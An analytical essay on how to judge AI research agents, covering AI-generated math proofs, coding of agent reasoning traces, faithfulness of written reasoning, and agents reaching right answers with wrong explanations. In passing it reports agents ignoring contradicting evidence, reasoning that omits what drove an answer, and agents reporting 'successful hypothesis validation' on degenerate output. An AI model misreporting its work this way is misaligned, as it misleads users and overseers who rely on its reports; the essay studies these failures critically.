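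An earlier result came closer to that experiment. In August, Claude raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to obey the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reports that it tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 copies of itself, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. But the paper, which lists Claude (2026) as its author, states that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and "guided the investigation", so the human role may have been larger than the news account suggests. The scaffold supplied many attempts and a way to filter them, but measuring what the 60 copies added would require repeating the effort without them.

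OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture raises the same question. The conjecture, from 1991, concerns how strongly waves can focus and for how long. According to a Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, the company obtained the AI-generated proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. The key step in the proof was constructing a new auxiliary equation. The report credits OpenAI's models with the proof but does not describe the scaffold or any human guidance.

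OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the hundreds of results released on 6 October to an internal model and puts the average computation at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, conclude that this rules out the swarms of 10,000 agents that OpenAI had used before. This suggests that the results are due to the model rather than a huge number of parallel attempts, though three hours still leaves room for retries and checking. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts.

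Leech and colleagues also report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, of which OpenAI counts 63 percent as full solutions. By that count, the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems, which is impressive for open questions but far from reliable.

Mathematics suits repeated attempts and selection unusually well. Lean rejects any invalid proof of the statement it has to check, so more attempts can only help. Most experimental sciences have no such checker. Even in mathematics, though, selection can keep only what the model is able to write. No realistic number of random attempts would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so these results are strong evidence of mathematical reasoning by the combined system of model, scaffold and, in Alpöge's case, mathematician.

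OpenAI could measure the scaffold's contribution by giving the same base model the 372 problems without the scaffold, at the same cost. The test would have to use weights from before the release, since the solutions are now online.

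## Reading the record of how the agent reached its answer

A proof that Lean accepts is valid however its author found it. In an experimental science, an agent can reach the right answer by a lucky guess, or by an argument that fails on the next sample, and score the same as if it had worked carefully. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) notes that nearly all benchmarks for research agents score only the end result, which can hide large differences in how agents work. In a pilot analysis with a language model as judge, Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, found that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each succeeded in 84 to 89 percent of their runs, yet Claude made about 30 times as many errors along the way as GPT-5.4. Traces of an agent's steps can therefore help to show whether it reasoned scientifically.

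### Labelling steps and counting patterns

Ríos-García and colleagues turned traces into diagrams. Their scheme labels each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgment about what the evidence means, an update of a belief, or a commitment to an answer that the evidence doesn't yet fully support. It links a hypothesis to the test that addresses it, the test to its result, and the result to any judgment that draws on it. An update links an old hypothesis to its replacement. Many reasoning failures then appear as missing links, which a program can count.

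Here is a short invented trace from the ion task, where the metal could be silver, lead or barium and is in fact lead.

| Step | What the agent does or sees | Label | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes that the metal is probably lead and the salt probably a nitrate | Two hypotheses | Step 2 tests the first; nothing tests the second |
| 2 | Adds potassium chromate | Test | Addresses the lead hypothesis |
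| 3 | Yellow solid | Evidence | Result of step 2 |
| 4 | Writes that yellow means lead chromate | Judgment | Draws on step 3 |
| 5 | Adds hydrochloric acid to a fresh portion | Test | Follows from step 4 |
| 6 | White solid | Evidence | Result of step 5; no later step uses it |
| 7 | Answers "lead" | Commitment | Draws on step 4 only |

The agent earns full marks. But a yellow solid also fits barium, and the agent never used the white solid, which rules barium out. A program would count one piece of ignored evidence, one untested claim and no revisions. Only the ignored evidence is a real fault. The untested claim was about the nitrate, which the task didn't ask about, and the agent had nothing to revise because its first hypothesis was right. Counts from real traces probably mix serious and harmless cases in the same way.

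### Patterns in about 620 traces

Ríos-García and colleagues applied the scheme to about 620 traces from their eight domains. The table shows the percentage of traces that contain each pattern.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores some evidence | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Leaves a hypothesis untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Revises a belief after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
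| Never revises a belief | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Runs several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

In the trace of one of the serious failures, Claude had to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. The ester's simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the mismatch on the simulation and submitted the ester anyway.

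The percentages are easy to misread, though, because they are shares of all traces, including those where nothing contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26 percent of the time, which sounds like a share of the traces that contained such evidence. Claude revised a belief after refutation in 41 percent of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23 percent, so it may have responded properly more often than not when it noticed a contradiction.

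The 68 percent figure has a different problem, because a trace counts toward it if the agent ignores even one result. If an agent ignores a random 5 percent of its results, 40 percent of its traces with 10 results will contain an ignored one, as will 79 percent of those with 30. Claude made the most tool calls of the three models and solved the most tasks, yet it has the highest rate of ignored evidence. The share of results that an agent ignores would be a better measure.

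Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that the agents don't adapt their reasoning to the problem. They found ignored evidence in 82 percent of traces from routine procedures, 66 percent from retrosynthesis and 60 percent from hypothesis-driven tasks. In each group, at most 10 percent of traces included several independent tests of one hypothesis, and untested claims were more common in hypothesis-driven tasks (63 percent) than overall. The rarity of independent tests supports their conclusion, since hypothesis-driven tasks call for such tests most. The figures for ignored evidence are less convincing, because the rate is 22 points lower in hypothesis-driven tasks, where evidence matters most, than in routine procedures. The labeling scheme also counts every tool response as evidence, even a confirmation that a file was saved, which probably inflates the rate for routine work.

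### Checking the labels

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, labelled its own traces and those of its competitors. The labels don't seem biased in its favor on ignored evidence, where its own rate is the worst. Three experts who checked 25 traces agreed with Claude on 95.7 percent of labels and links, and with one another on 92.6 percent.

However, the experts appear to have reviewed only the labels and links that Claude proposed, and they marked nearly all of these as correct. This check can miss links that Claude left out, and a missing link counts as ignored evidence or an untested claim. Claude was told to omit a link when in doubt. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily overlook an agent's use of a result much later in the run.

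In the published example of ignored evidence, an agent retrieved a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, and the coding treats the list as unused. But the agent soon wrote that it was looking back at the list to focus on molecules with a methyl ester group. It then simulated a molecule too small to be on the list, so it used the evidence badly but did not ignore it altogether. The appendix also gives inconsistent rates of ignored evidence, with 88 percent for both Claude and GPT-4o in the text but 81 and 77 percent in the table.

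Even with perfect labels, the rates would be hard to judge because nobody has coded chemists' records of the same tasks in the same way. Chemists also make passing interpretations that they never test separately, so we can't tell whether untested claims in 53 percent of traces are unusual.

The most important limitation for judging scaffolds is that Ríos-García and colleagues coded only ReAct traces, because those contain written reasoning. They write that the patterns persist across scaffolds, but their coding can't show this because it didn't compare scaffolds.

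### Whether the written reasoning drives the answer

Coding a trace also assumes that the agent's written reasoning reflects the computation that produced its choices. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) examined how often a model's answer depended on individual steps of its written reasoning. For general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary on sentiment and mathematics questions. For o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason with reinforcement learning, 74 to 88 percent were necessary on five of six tasks. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how the answer was produced for some models than for others.

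A model's stated reasoning can also leave out what most influenced its answer. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied cases where models were supposed to follow a source document but overrode it. GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the override. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares the problem to that of a fitness trainer coaching by phone, who hears sounds of effort but can't tell whether the client is doing the crunches.

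Such errors can make the agent's reasoning look worse or better than it was. An agent may use a result without writing that it did, so a coder counts the result as ignored. Or it may write a tidy argument for an answer it reached some other way. The agent's own verdict on its work is even weaker evidence. *Why LLMs Aren’t Scientists Yet*, an account of four attempts at automated research, describes agents that reported "successful hypothesis validation" when the output was plainly degenerate, such as an error of exactly zero.

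Tool calls are firmer evidence, because an agent that never requested a test did not run one. An experimenter could check whether an agent used a particular result by changing that result in a saved trace and restarting the run from there. If the agent used the result, its later actions or answer should change. This would work even for models that do most of their reasoning in private text, as many current ones do.

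### Starting from part of an earlier run

Ríos-García and colleagues did something close to this by starting new runs from part of an earlier one, although they supplied whole sequences of steps instead of changing single results. They chose tasks that the agents solved in 20 to 80 percent of runs and ran each condition 15 times. Good opening steps helped the agents with a routine task, but on the ion, molecular-structure and retrosynthesis tasks, the agents improved only when given nearly the whole solution.

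One reason may be that the opening steps contained little of value. In the ion task, a run may well begin by listing the reagents and candidate ions, which an agent would do anyway, and the results that distinguish the ions come later.

The effect of steps from failed runs is a stronger sign that agents revise their conclusions poorly. These steps did far more harm on the ion and molecular-structure tasks than on the machine-learning tasks, where agents still succeeded at least 40 percent of the time. Wrong conclusions in the history evidently make these agents less likely to succeed. In the ion task, though, the failed run may also have used up much of the limited sample, leaving too little for the tests the agent needed.

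Ríos-García and colleagues also report that in the hypothesis-driven domains, the chance that all runs succeed falls below 5 percent by the fourth to sixth run. An agent with an independent 50 percent chance of success on each run would do about the same, since its chance of five successes in a row is about 3 percent. The fall matters to anyone who needs reliable answers, but it adds no separate evidence of bad reasoning.

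### Making the agent record its beliefs

Besides supplying a good start, a scaffold can prompt the agent to reconsider its hypotheses as results arrive. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold of this kind. It keeps every hypothesis in a registry with the probability the agent assigns to it. The agent can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a check, and it can declare a hypothesis supported only at 0.8 or above and refuted only at 0.2 or below.

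They tested it with GPT-5.5 on questions about why a simulated material prefers one crystal structure over another. They also ran an ordinary planning agent with the same model and computing tools, and coded both agents' steps with a scheme much like the one above. The planning agent spent 83 percent of its steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates. The agent with the registry moved from evidence to a belief update with a probability of 0.78.

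This is the closest thing to a replication on a 2026 model, but it has only three runs per agent. The contrast also comes partly from the study's design, because the registry includes a tool for updating beliefs, while the planning agent could revise its beliefs without stating a probability. The comparison measures which steps the agents took, not whether the registry led to better answers. No hypothesis that started above 0.7 was refuted, and Takahara and Mizoguchi note that the agent may have chosen its favourites well or may not have tested them severely enough.

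The models in the original study are well behind current ones. According to Science News, agents with reasoning models have not yet been tested on the benchmark, although GPT-OSS-120B does generate reasoning text before it answers. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science News that language models typically fail to incorporate new data as they work through a problem.

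Results from newer models count against such a general claim. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared models' stated probabilities with those that Bayes' rule prescribes. In one test, the model had to classify a protein in an invented world with its own experiments and terminology. Models without built-in reasoning generally broke the rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities when a formula was available, and stayed consistent over more than ten results. With code tools, they came close even when no exact formula existed.

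In that test, the researchers supplied the possible classes and starting probabilities and asked for the updated beliefs. The results therefore show that the models can revise beliefs correctly when asked, but an agent in a long investigation must also recognise when to do so. A scaffold that prompts the model at the right moment could elicit this ability. The extra accuracy from running code, however, comes from computation outside the model. Rowstron and Chadha reported that GPT-5.5 discovered all five rules of an invented chemistry, which also required it to use experimental results, though again a scaffold prescribed the steps.

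### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent may test its idea, get a result that holds up and still misunderstand why it holds up. In the ICML workshop paper *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) examined 28 runs in a particle-physics simulation. The agent had to distinguish muons from electrons by the arrival times of the light they produce in ice. One good measure is the fraction of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 metres, this fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

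None of the five Claude Opus 4.6 agents given an open-ended prompt chose this measure. Three calculated something similar, the fraction of photons in the first 20 to 25 percent of each event's own time span. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, with 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The fraction is higher for electrons because their events contain about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones lengthen the time span, so most of the others fall in its first quarter. The difference disappears at 25 metres, where both particles leave only about four photons. The agents attributed the difference at 10 metres to electrons producing a sharper burst of early light, but muons produce the sharper burst.

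Eulig found results that looked right but came from wrong reasoning in 4 of 20 Claude runs and in 3 of 8 runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. The abstract of *Position* on the conference website gives the Gemini count as 4 of 8. The extra case is probably a run that the full paper classes as an ordinary failure. Its claimed result was close to chance when Eulig recalculated it. Eulig classified all the runs alone and claims only to show that the problem exists, not how common it is.

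One of the prompts was a simple scaffold with five steps, including one to challenge the conclusions. Claude made the error in none of five runs with this prompt and three of five with the open-ended one, but a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in six. Both Gemini runs with the five-step prompt contained the error. Four of the five Claude agents given the five-step prompt settled on a photon count or a statistical classifier, so the prompt may have steered them away from explaining the timing instead of helping them explain it correctly.

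Eulig proposes a check that doesn't depend on whether the written explanation matches the model's internal computation. A reviewer uses the explanation to predict what happens under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then tests the prediction by looking at the data or running the simulation for those conditions. This exposed four of the seven wrong explanations. Exposing the other three required a second check, calculating the good measure, which a reviewer would not know in a real discovery. Eulig designed both checks after coding the runs, so their success rate on new cases is unknown.

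*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) scored predictions and explanations separately. A Claude Code agent had to infer laws of motion from data, mostly in worlds where the familiar law was slightly wrong. In 20 trials with readable answers, it got both the law and the predictions right in four, only the predictions in six, only the law in three, and neither in seven. In one trial about drag, the agent fitted an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. The linear law passed the prediction test.

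In the gravity trials, by contrast, the agent recovered the altered exponent in four of five trials, where force fell off with distance to the power 2.3 instead of Newton's 2. Only one of the five passed the long-range prediction test. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned trials, so the counts are not reliable rates. In one gravity trial, though, the agent explicitly rejected Newton's value because the orbit gradually rotated, which is a clear case of an agent revising a familiar belief because of evidence.
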